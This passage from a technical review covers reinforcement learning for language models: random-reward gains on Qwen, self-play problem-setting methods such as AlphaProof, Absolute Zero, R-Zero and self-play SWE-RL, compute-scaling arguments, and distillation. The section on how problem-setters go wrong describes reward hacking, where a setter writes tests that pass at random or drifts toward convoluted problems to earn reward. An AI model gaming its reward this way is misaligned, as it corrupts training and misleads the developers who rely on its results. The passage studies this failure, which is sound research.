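In 2025, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers. Llama and OLMo-2 models trained the same way improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

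Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so whatever improved must already have been in the model. Researchers disagree about what it was:

- Qwen may have memorised part of the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the text for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.
- GRPO's limit on how far one update can change the model may favour habits that are already common. One of Qwen's habits is to reason in the form of computer code, which helps its accuracy.
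- Stronger models may benefit from becoming more confident in their usual answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) takes this view, and argues that its own training data did not overlap with Qwen's.

Formatting probably accounts for some of the gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and noted that the prompt had lowered the base model's starting score. The improvement was marginal for a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions.

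*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separates the model's effect on the outcome from the effect of chance. The study gave the same answers, with the same random rewards, to two copies of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its training. The outcomes still differed, which had to be due to what each copy had learned before.

These results weaken many claims about reinforcement learning that rest on Qwen2.5 models and older mathematics tests. A 20-point gain there may not be evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. Memorised problems can also distort the comparison at large *k* by raising the base model's coverage above what it could reach by reasoning. Yue and colleagues relied heavily on Qwen2.5 for mathematics, but they found the same pattern with Llama and in programming.

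### Larger models and common ground

The newest results support both views. In a small test by Verma, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. He calls the answer decisive, but if the test had 30 problems, the drop in pass@64 would be a single problem.

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a much clearer result in the other direction. The study trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model did better with eight attempts than the starting model did with 256. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6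 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

Formal specifications are probably much rarer in pre-training data than school mathematics, so this contrast fits Zhang and colleagues' account of the dispute. In their view, both sides are right about different problems, because reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable in subjects that pre-training has covered thoroughly and adds abilities where the base model has the necessary parts but has seldom combined them.

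A single training run can add some abilities and remove others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some previously unsolved problems became solvable, while a larger number stopped being solvable. The gains were therefore not visible in the total pass@256. If the losses come from training too long on problems the model already solves, better problem selection could prevent some of those losses.

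The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to depend on when it begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying it directly to a partly pre-trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics problems, while applying it after the model had learned to imitate worked solutions mainly raised pass@1. Pass@32 is a weak test of new ability, though, because it also rises when a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. If the success rate on a problem rises from 2% to 90%, pass@32 rises from 48% to nearly 100%.

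Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that longer training, better exploration and many rounds of interaction with an environment might go further. Their critics agree that reinforcement learning needs some existing ability to start from. The two sides now disagree mostly about how often training at the scale of the leading laboratories meets the conditions that favour new abilities. The language models in these comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero has 671 billion, and most of the problems require a single answer rather than a long series of actions.

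Progress may continue across several generations of models even if a single training run is limited. DeepSeek used R1-Zero's solutions to train R1, and OLMo-3's developers included reasoning traces in a late stage of pre-training. A base model that has imitated such solutions produces them more often, and the next round of reinforcement learning can start from there. However, Yang's results suggest that the returns may shrink. Nearly all of the 20 models had started from models that already imitated stronger reasoners, and further reinforcement learning helped them solve very few new problems.

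## Models that learn from problems they set themselves

AlphaZero never ran out of games at the right level because it played against itself. When a reasoning model trains on a fixed set of problems, the problems eventually become too easy. A language model would have an unlimited supply of suitable problems if it could write its own at the right difficulty and something could check the answers. Researchers have tried this with proofs, small programs, games and software bugs.

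### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is the closest counterpart to AlphaZero in mathematics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind described it in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Nature*. AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A Lean proof begins with a goal, the statement to prove. Each step settles a goal or replaces it with simpler ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

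Lean rejects invalid steps and lets the program return to any earlier point, so it simulates proofs as well as the rules of chess simulate games. As in AlphaZero, a network guides a tree search and learns from the results, which here are proofs.

Lean doesn't supply any problems, however, and mathematicians have written far fewer statements in Lean than in ordinary language. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations changed the meaning of the problem, but even these could be useful for training, because each was still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

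On the hardest problems, AlphaProof does extra training before it answers. A language model writes many variants of the target problem, such as special cases, and AlphaProof learns from these before returning to the original. If a problem asks about all whole numbers, a variant might ask only about the even ones. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that a fixed Gemini model wrote the variants, so the problem-setter did not improve along with the solver.

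Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that its systems had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, and a separate geometry system solved the fourth. The score was equivalent to a silver medal, but *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025) reports that reaching it took several days of computation, while human contestants have nine hours for all six problems. AlphaProof spent part of the extra time learning from variants of the problems, so its score also reflects what it learned after seeing the problems.

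AI mathematics has since advanced well beyond this result. In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the next Olympiad, solving five of the six problems within the contest's time limit and writing their proofs in ordinary language. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a Lean-based system from the company Harmonic, solved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with little human help. By late 2026, the leading models were being used for research mathematics rather than competition problems. The companies have published too little about how they trained these models to show whether self-written problems contributed.

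### Absolute Zero

AlphaProof's training started from problems that people had written. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that doesn't use such problems. A single model writes and solves small programming tasks, and a Python interpreter checks the results by running the programs.

Each task has a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results. For the input 1, 2, 3, the output is 12. Hiding one of the three parts gives three kinds of task:

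- **Deduction:** the model gets the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the model gets the program and the output, and looks for an input. Any list that adds up to 6 is correct here.
- **Induction:** the model gets several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python tests it on further inputs that the model hasn't seen.

The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. Training then repeats four steps:

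1. The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the program and rejects it if it crashes, uses risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the task.
3. The model tries to solve the task several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. Training rewards the model both for solving tasks and for writing suitable ones.

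The reward for writing a task is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts that solve the task. The reward is 0.875 if one attempt in eight succeeds and 0.125 if seven do. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the model can still solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Very hard tasks earn less on average, though, because all the attempts may fail, which earns no reward. With eight attempts and a true success rate *p*, the average reward is 1 − *p* − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>, which is highest when *p* is about 26%.

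The researchers tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics problems and averaged the two scores:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

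Larger models gained more. The 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics, although it had practised only on programs. Overall, it scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

That lead depended on the starting model. The best competitor, at 48.6, had started from the ordinary version of Qwen2.5, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from that version. With Llama, training on human-written problems gained 4.5 points, compared with 3.2 for Absolute Zero. Self-written tasks were roughly as useful as these human datasets, which is impressive for a method that needs no dataset. Some of the gain in mathematics may not have come from the tasks, since Qwen2.5 models have also improved at mathematics after training with random rewards.

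Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the model gained from learning to write better tasks. When they trained it only to solve tasks and asked it to write them without that training, the score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell further, to 43.8, when they stopped showing the model its earlier tasks, so variety mattered more here than the reward for difficulty.

### Votes, games and software bugs

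A Python interpreter can't check most questions in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the interpreter with a vote. They start with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each question ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as the correct one. The Challenger's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

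minus a penalty for questions that resemble each other. Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, so the reward is highest when half of them agree. The Solver then trains on questions for which three to seven of its ten answers agreed.

Qwen3-4B-Base's average score across seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds of 15 training steps each, then fell. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round. Training the Challenger mattered in this case, because an untrained one produced only a little over a third of the gain. But on the 2025 AIME, one of the two hardest tests, the trained model scored no better than the base model.

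In a game, the rules determine who wins, so no vote is needed. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. After 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 44.5% on average across eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, up from 34.0%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model scored 39.7%.

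The paper attributes this to habits that carry over from games, such as considering each case separately and calculating expected values. But training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, and a game with only six possible deals and a known solution seems unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics. Playing may instead have made the model use reasoning habits it already had. That would also fit the gain of only 2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions.

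Software is a much richer environment. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, gave a model real software projects without bug reports or instructions for running the tests. To set a bug, the model removes code or undoes an old change so that some tests fail, then weakens those tests to hide the damage. Automatic checks confirm that the bug is real. As solver, the same model sees which tests were weakened and tries to repair the code so that the original tests pass. A failed repair can become a new bug for the solver.

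The researchers started from a 32-billion-parameter coding model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Over 150 training steps, it gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. Throughout the run, it scored higher than a copy trained on human-written bug reports and tests. Rewarding the bug-setter for difficulty made almost no difference here either. Wei and colleagues suggest that a single success rate, measured over a few attempts, gives the bug-setter too little information about what makes a bug useful.

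| Method | Source of problems | What decides the reward | Gain in points | How long it improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Model's own programs | Python | 3.2 to 13.2 | The 3-billion-parameter model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones continued |
| R-Zero | Model's own questions | Majority vote | 6.5 with Qwen3-4B-Base | Three rounds, then a decline |
| SPIRAL | Games against itself | Rules of the game | 10.5 with Qwen3-4B-Base | Run of 400 steps |
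| Self-play SWE-RL | Bugs in real projects | Software tests | 10.4 and 7.8 | Run of 150 steps |

The gains come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods.

The software method still depends on human work, because people wrote the projects and their tests. Wei and colleagues see this as an advantage. They argue that someone who could only experiment with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python but would never discover most of the knowledge in real software. On this view, an endless supply of problems isn't enough if they only cover what the model and the interpreter already contain.

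### How problem-setters go wrong

A chess program is rewarded for playing well, which also makes it a useful opponent. But a problem-setter is rewarded when the solver succeeds at a particular rate, and it can reach that rate without writing useful problems.

Wei and colleagues describe some ways a problem-setter could exploit its reward. A bug-setter that controls the tests could write one that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the solver does. The success rate would then be close to ideal, but the solver would learn nothing. If the researchers banned randomness, the setter could write a test whose result depends on an arbitrary calculation from the text of the solution. A setter could also concentrate on one narrow skill, for example by adding digits to a multiplication problem each time the solver improves. Wei and colleagues conclude that researchers should not let a problem-setter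 optimise its reward too far. AlphaZero did not need this limit, because a stronger opponent only improved its training.

Bailey and colleagues saw a less deliberate version of this problem in Lean. When they rewarded the setter only for difficulty, it began to write long statements with many alternatives joined by "or". These made up over 80% of its problems, compared with under 10% of the original ones, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver got more problems it could learn from, but they helped it less with the problems the researchers wanted it to solve.

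Problems can also become too similar or too simple. When Wei and colleagues asked the model for bugs without further guidance, it made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the setter's questions stagnate early in R-Zero's kind of training, around the time the solver stops improving. The paper suggests this happens because no rules check a question in ordinary language the way a game's rules check a move. It proposes blocking random parts of the setter's vocabulary so that the setter can't keep writing the same thing.

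Voting adds the risk of learning from wrong answers. In the earlier problem, the remainder of 3<sup>100</sup> divided by 7 is 4. Suppose four of ten attempts miscount and answer 5, three answer 4, and the other three each give a different answer. Because 5 wins the vote, training rewards the miscount and discourages the correct solutions. The next vote on a similar problem is then even more likely to go wrong.

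In R-Zero, the majority answer was correct for about 79% of the questions in the first round but only 63% in the third, as the questions became harder. The method makes this worse by choosing questions to which the Solver gives conflicting answers, since the majority answer is least reliable on these.

Training on voted answers can work well when the problems are suitable. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with training on the true answers, using past AIME problems. The resulting models averaged 71.1% with voted answers and 71.7% with true answers on four mathematics tests. The training problems were well posed and written by people, and the starting model was already good at mathematics. A model that writes its own questions and keeps making them harder soon loses both advantages.

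The solver can also stop the loop. Bailey and colleagues found that, with one common type of reinforcement learning, the solver's attempts became so alike that it solved each problem either every time or never. Every problem then earned the setter a reward of zero, so the setter could not learn either.

### Longer runs in 2026

In 2026, researchers concentrated on keeping these loops going. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls stability the central finding of this research. The position paper *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a usual pattern of fast early gains, then collapse within a few rounds as the problems become trivial or unsolvable. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once a model has learned all it can from its own data, further training resembles imitating its own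 outputs.

Bailey and colleagues report the longest run with detailed measurements. They began with 3,323 Lean problems and a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write proofs. For each unsolved problem, a setter writes a simpler, related one. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores the new problem for relevance and clarity. This score is multiplied by the reward for difficulty, so convoluted problems earn the setter little reward.

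Over 200 rounds, this method kept solving new problems, including some that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Of the 1,346 problems in that group, it solved nearly 10%. To estimate where the progress would end, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of problems solved at least once:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*C* is the number of attempts so far, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the share solved at the start, and *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the number of attempts at the halfway point, and *B* sets how sharply the curve rises. The fitted ceiling was 67.1%, about 7 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the Guide it was 65.5%, a small difference given that the estimate varied by about 1.1% when the researchers left out half the data.

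They also tried a fixed setter like AlphaProof's. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the setter wrote, and fewer of its problems remained useful. A setter that learns therefore helps in a long training run, provided something keeps its problems relevant.

After about 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more of the 3,323 problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. But the large model had only four attempts at each problem, while the small one had well over a thousand and had trained on these problems. The result shows that the loop can find proofs, but not that the small model became better at mathematics than the large one. The curve fitted to the small model's results also levels off with about a third of the problems unsolved.

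Other researchers bring in outside material to keep the problems useful. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows R-Zero's Challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human problems into the Solver's training. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a model write optimisation problems, then solves them with conventional software to get reliable answers. *LongZero* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning over long texts. These methods cover more kinds of task, but they rely on human examples or a reliable checker for each one.

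None of these loops has shown improvement as long and steep as AlphaZero's. In chess, AlphaZero went from random moves to beating the best conventional program in a single run. The language models had already learned from human text, and most gained between 3 and 13 percentage points on standard tests before they levelled off, declined or their short runs ended. Test percentages can't be compared directly with Elo ratings, but no published loop has taken a language model from beginner to superhuman across a broad subject.

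The published runs may understate what the method can do. In both Absolute Zero and R-Zero, larger models kept improving for longer, and the software model improved throughout its 150 training steps. Nearly all these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than R1-Zero. Larger models might write better problems, as Bailey and colleagues expect, but they might also get better at earning the setter's reward without writing useful problems.

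## What reinforcement learning costs in computing power

By the end of its training, R1-Zero generated thousands of tokens for each reward it received, whereas its base model had learned from every token in pre-training. Reinforcement learning therefore gives a model far less information for the same computing power, and researchers disagree about how much this will slow progress as training runs grow.

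### Information per unit of computing

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimated the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) by counting bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of up to about 100,000. If the model gave every token equal probability, the correct next token would provide about 16 bits of information. Text becomes more predictable as the model learns, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pre-training.

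When a verifier only marks an attempt right or wrong, the reward carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. For a success rate *p*, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a success rate of 50%, the model gets exactly 1 bit of information per attempt. At 1% it gets 0.08 bits, 0.066 from successes and 0.014 from failures, because nearly every attempt fails and the model learns little from a failure it could have predicted. At 99% it also gets only 0.08 bits.

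| Length of attempt | Success rate | Bits per attempt, at most | Information from pre-training on as many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 50% | 1 | 3,000 times as much |
| 10,000 tokens | 50% | 1 | 30,000 times |
| 10,000 tokens | 1% | 0.08 | 370,000 times |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 50% | 1 | 3 million times |

Ord puts the overall loss at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The upper end applies to the longest tasks that AI agents could do in 2025. METR, an organisation that measures which tasks AI systems can complete, let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, most of which may have been input. Ord guessed from this that the model wrote about a million tokens per attempt.

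A reward with more than two levels, such as the share of tests a program passes, can carry more than one bit of information, though Ord doubts that a model can extract more than a few useful bits from it. AlphaZero avoided this limit by using computing power to search at every move, which gave the network a full set of move probabilities to learn from. DeepSeek could not make a similar search work for ordinary text.

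These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns that models may learn far less in both kinds of training. His best guess as to why reinforcement learning has still worked so well is that it teaches a few skills in depth, whereas pre-training covers thousands of subjects that no developer was aiming at. If so, a higher score on a trained skill will be weaker evidence of progress in other skills than it was in the years of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

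An experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, partly supports this. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Training Gemma to imitate worked solutions instead made it worse on every other kind of task they tested. Some of the narrowness may therefore come from training on a single subject, whichever method the developer uses.

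### What a bit is worth

A bit of information about what works may be more useful than a bit about which word came next. Ord concedes this, noting that a model in pre-training also learns the exact wording of hastily written internet comments.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested the idea by limiting how much a model could change. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only a handful of added numbers, which adjust the model's existing parameters in fixed directions. One copy learned by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and another by imitating worked solutions:

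| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a worked solution contains its author's phrasing as well as the method, and imitation gives the model no signal about which of the two matters. A reward depends only on whether the answer was right, so over many attempts the irrelevant differences average out.

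The gain on GSM8K probably overstates what the model learned. In the paper's second experiment, the same untrained model scored 88% on these problems, so much of the first rise may have come from adapting to the prompt or the answer format. The results on harder problems are more convincing. With 13 trained numbers, the average score over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion parameters could change. Those 13 numbers take up 208 bits, too few to store much new knowledge. The experiment shows that a sparse reward is enough to bring out a skill the model nearly has, but it is weak evidence that such a reward can teach the model something unfamiliar.

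### Why a constant penalty doesn't flatten the curve

A low information rate makes reinforcement learning expensive, but it doesn't follow that the returns diminish faster as developers scale it up. Suppose that a model's score *S* rises by *b* points every time its computing power *C* grows tenfold:

$$S = a + b\log_{10} C$$

If reinforcement learning needs *k* times as much computing for the same lesson, *C* becomes *C*/*k*, and the line becomes

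$$S = (a - b\log_{10} k) + b\log_{10} C$$

The penalty lowers the whole line but leaves its slope at *b*. A penalty of 10,000 puts reinforcement learning four tenfold increases in computing power behind, but the next tenfold increase adds as many points as it would without the penalty.

The line gets flatter only if the penalty grows during training, which can happen when attempts get longer. R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. If the length of an attempt rises in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total computing rises with the square of that number, so a hundred times the computing allows only ten times as many attempts. A score that depends on the logarithm of the number of attempts then climbs half as steeply. Developers could limit this effect by controlling the length of attempts, although harder problems often need long ones.

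### Ord's comparison of training and run-time computing

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the slopes of two curves of o1's AIME scores. One plots the scores against the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots them against run-time computing, the computing power a model uses while it answers.

| | Run-time computing | Reinforcement learning |
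|---|---|---|
| Effect of 100 times more | From about 20% to 80% | From about 33% to 66% |
| Gain from each tenfold step | 30 points | 16 to 17 points |
| Needed to go from 20% to 80% | 100 times more | About 10,000 times more |

The last figure is rounded. At 16.5 points per tenfold step, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord gets 10,000 by treating the slope as exactly half that of the other curve. A later OpenAI chart, which covers the training of both o1 and o3, shows a similar result, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

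Ord also compares finished models. OpenAI's o3 received about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to match its performance. On two other tests, GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, which would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. But OpenAI hadn't said how much GPT-5 received, so this comparison can't confirm the pattern.

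A developer pays for training once but pays for run-time computing every time someone uses the model. For a popular model, more reinforcement learning can therefore be cheaper than generating more tokens, even if it takes ten times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from three times as many tokens.

It was especially cheap at first, because developers started with so little of it. Ord's illustration has reinforcement learning at 1% of pre-training computing for o1 and 10% for o3. Continuing the same arithmetic gives:

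| Reinforcement learning (pre-training = 1) | Total training computing | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

On a straight line, every row adds the same number of points. The first steps add almost no compute, while the later ones multiply the total used for training. Ord concludes that the recent gains depended on the low starting point and that the stage when gains took little extra compute is nearly over. In his original October 2025 post, he expected one more jump in reasoning ability, from a further tenfold increase in compute. A month later, he allowed for one or two jumps, from a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase.

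He also estimates how much more reinforcement learning would match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which used to come from about 100 times more pre-training. Two earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times more run-time computing has the same effect. Doubling the number of tenfold steps, from three to six, gives 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. For a model like xAI's Grok 4, already trained on 200,000 chips, that would require a million data centres of the same size. This estimate is much less certain than the AIME slope because it multiplies two rough conversion rates, and one of the two earlier studies is Jones's work on the board game Hex.

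### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, answered in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts that run-time computing is often the more efficient way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve, but adds that reinforcement learning also lets a model do some tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of run-time computing.

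Epoch AI objects mainly to how little data supports the figure of 10,000. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers. He has since reproduced a version that shows the relative scale and confirms the 100-fold range, which answers part of the objection. The curves still come from one company and mostly from one mathematics competition.

OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. According to Epoch AI, developers have probably improved their algorithms and training problems considerably since o1 and o3. The reply's main evidence is a study in which a better method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If OpenAI's slope has doubled since o1, going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 100 times as much reinforcement learning instead of 10,000 times as much.

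### ScaleRL and the S-shaped curve

Epoch relies on a study by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model. The model trained on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the set several times. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 other problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each.

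They fitted the results with the S-shaped curve that Bailey and colleagues later applied to Lean proofs, but used computing power instead of the number of attempts. When the steepness *B* is 2, close to the value for the study's final method in one comparison, the model has made half of its possible gain at *C*<sub>mid</sub>, 10% at a third of that computing power and 90% at three times as much. Any further computing power can add at most the remaining 10%.

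The curve separates changes that get the model to the same ceiling sooner from changes that raise the ceiling. For example, letting the chips that write attempts keep going while others update the model saved a lot of idle time but hardly moved the ceiling. The most surprising change that did raise it was more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. The programs that wrote attempts and the programs that learned from them had calculated slightly different token probabilities. The added precision reduced this mismatch, and the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%.

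Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL, with an estimated ceiling of 61%, higher than those of the four established methods they compared it with. Some of those methods were ahead early in training but fell behind later. Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 also slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling, so a developer who relied on short runs would have picked the wrong method and the wrong length limit.

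To test the curve's predictions, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and extended it to 100,000. The later scores fell close to the extended curve. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores up to 45,000. These forecasts are useful for planning a training run, but they cover two- to threefold increases in computing power, while Ord's argument concerns increases of 10,000-fold and more. Cheng and colleagues later tested both S-shaped curves and straight lines, and found that their reliability depended on the training data and the subject.

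ScaleRL is evidence against treating o1's slope as a fixed property of reinforcement learning. But its curves also level off, which makes unlimited scaling less plausible than a straight line would. The ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems, so harder problems or a better base model might raise it. Scout, for instance, needed only a sixth as much reinforcement learning to outperform the smaller model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) likewise found that larger models learn more from the same amount of computing, although the advantage grows more slowly as models get bigger. A better base model therefore needs less computing for reinforcement learning, which offsets some of the computing used to build it.

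### The share that developers spend on reinforcement learning

In mid-2025, SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, reported that laboratories generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. A few developers have since given figures, or enough information to estimate them:

| Model | Date | Computing for reinforcement learning | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
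| R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% of pre-training | Khatri and colleagues, from DeepSeek's figures |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About equal to pre-training | xAI's launch chart, as read by Ord |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | More than pre-training, counting all post-training | Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | 85% of the total, including other additional training | Cursor |

Cursor makes a coding assistant and builds its Composer models on other developers' base models. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company says it used 20 times more reinforcement learning than for the previous version, and that coding ability kept improving. In this one case, a developer went past the point where Ord expected the expense to become a problem and still found it worthwhile. But Cursor measured the improvement on its own private benchmark, and a company that starts from someone else's base model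 will naturally spend most of its computing power on later training.

The largest developers disclose much less. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to using as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, but had not quite reached that point. There are no comparable public figures, so outsiders can't tell how much further these companies can scale up reinforcement learning without greatly increasing their total training compute.

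Reinforcement learning also takes up a larger share of the money spent on training than of the computing. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training, because a model writes its attempts token by token, which keeps the chips less busy. At the middle of each range, the same number of operations costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pre-training.

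### Distillation

Once a model has learned a skill by trial and error, other models can learn it far more cheaply. In *distillation*, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher, which is usually larger. The 800,000 examples DeepSeek assembled for R1 also served to train smaller models, and Guo and colleagues compared one of these with a model of the same size that had learned by reinforcement learning directly. On the 2024 AIME, the results were:

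| Starting model | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Imitating R1's examples | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Imitating R1's examples | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Imitating R1's examples | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps | 47.0% |

The 7-billion-parameter student beat a model more than four times its size that had to find its own solutions. Ord's arithmetic helps explain why. A correct solution of 10,000 tokens gives the student something to learn at each token, whereas the model that discovered it got at most one bit of information from the whole attempt. But the comparison leaves out the computing power DeepSeek used to train the teacher.

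A student that copies finished solutions has the weakness of all imitation learning, since it never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a remedy that resembles DAgger:

1. The student writes its own attempt at a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and calculates the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Every token gets a score, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
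4. Training makes tokens with high scores more probable and those with low scores less probable.

If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher would have given it 6%, the score is log 0.06 − log 0.6, or −2.3 with natural logarithms. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is zero. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, at the tokens where it made them. It can be scored before it finishes its attempt, and the teacher doesn't have to generate any text.

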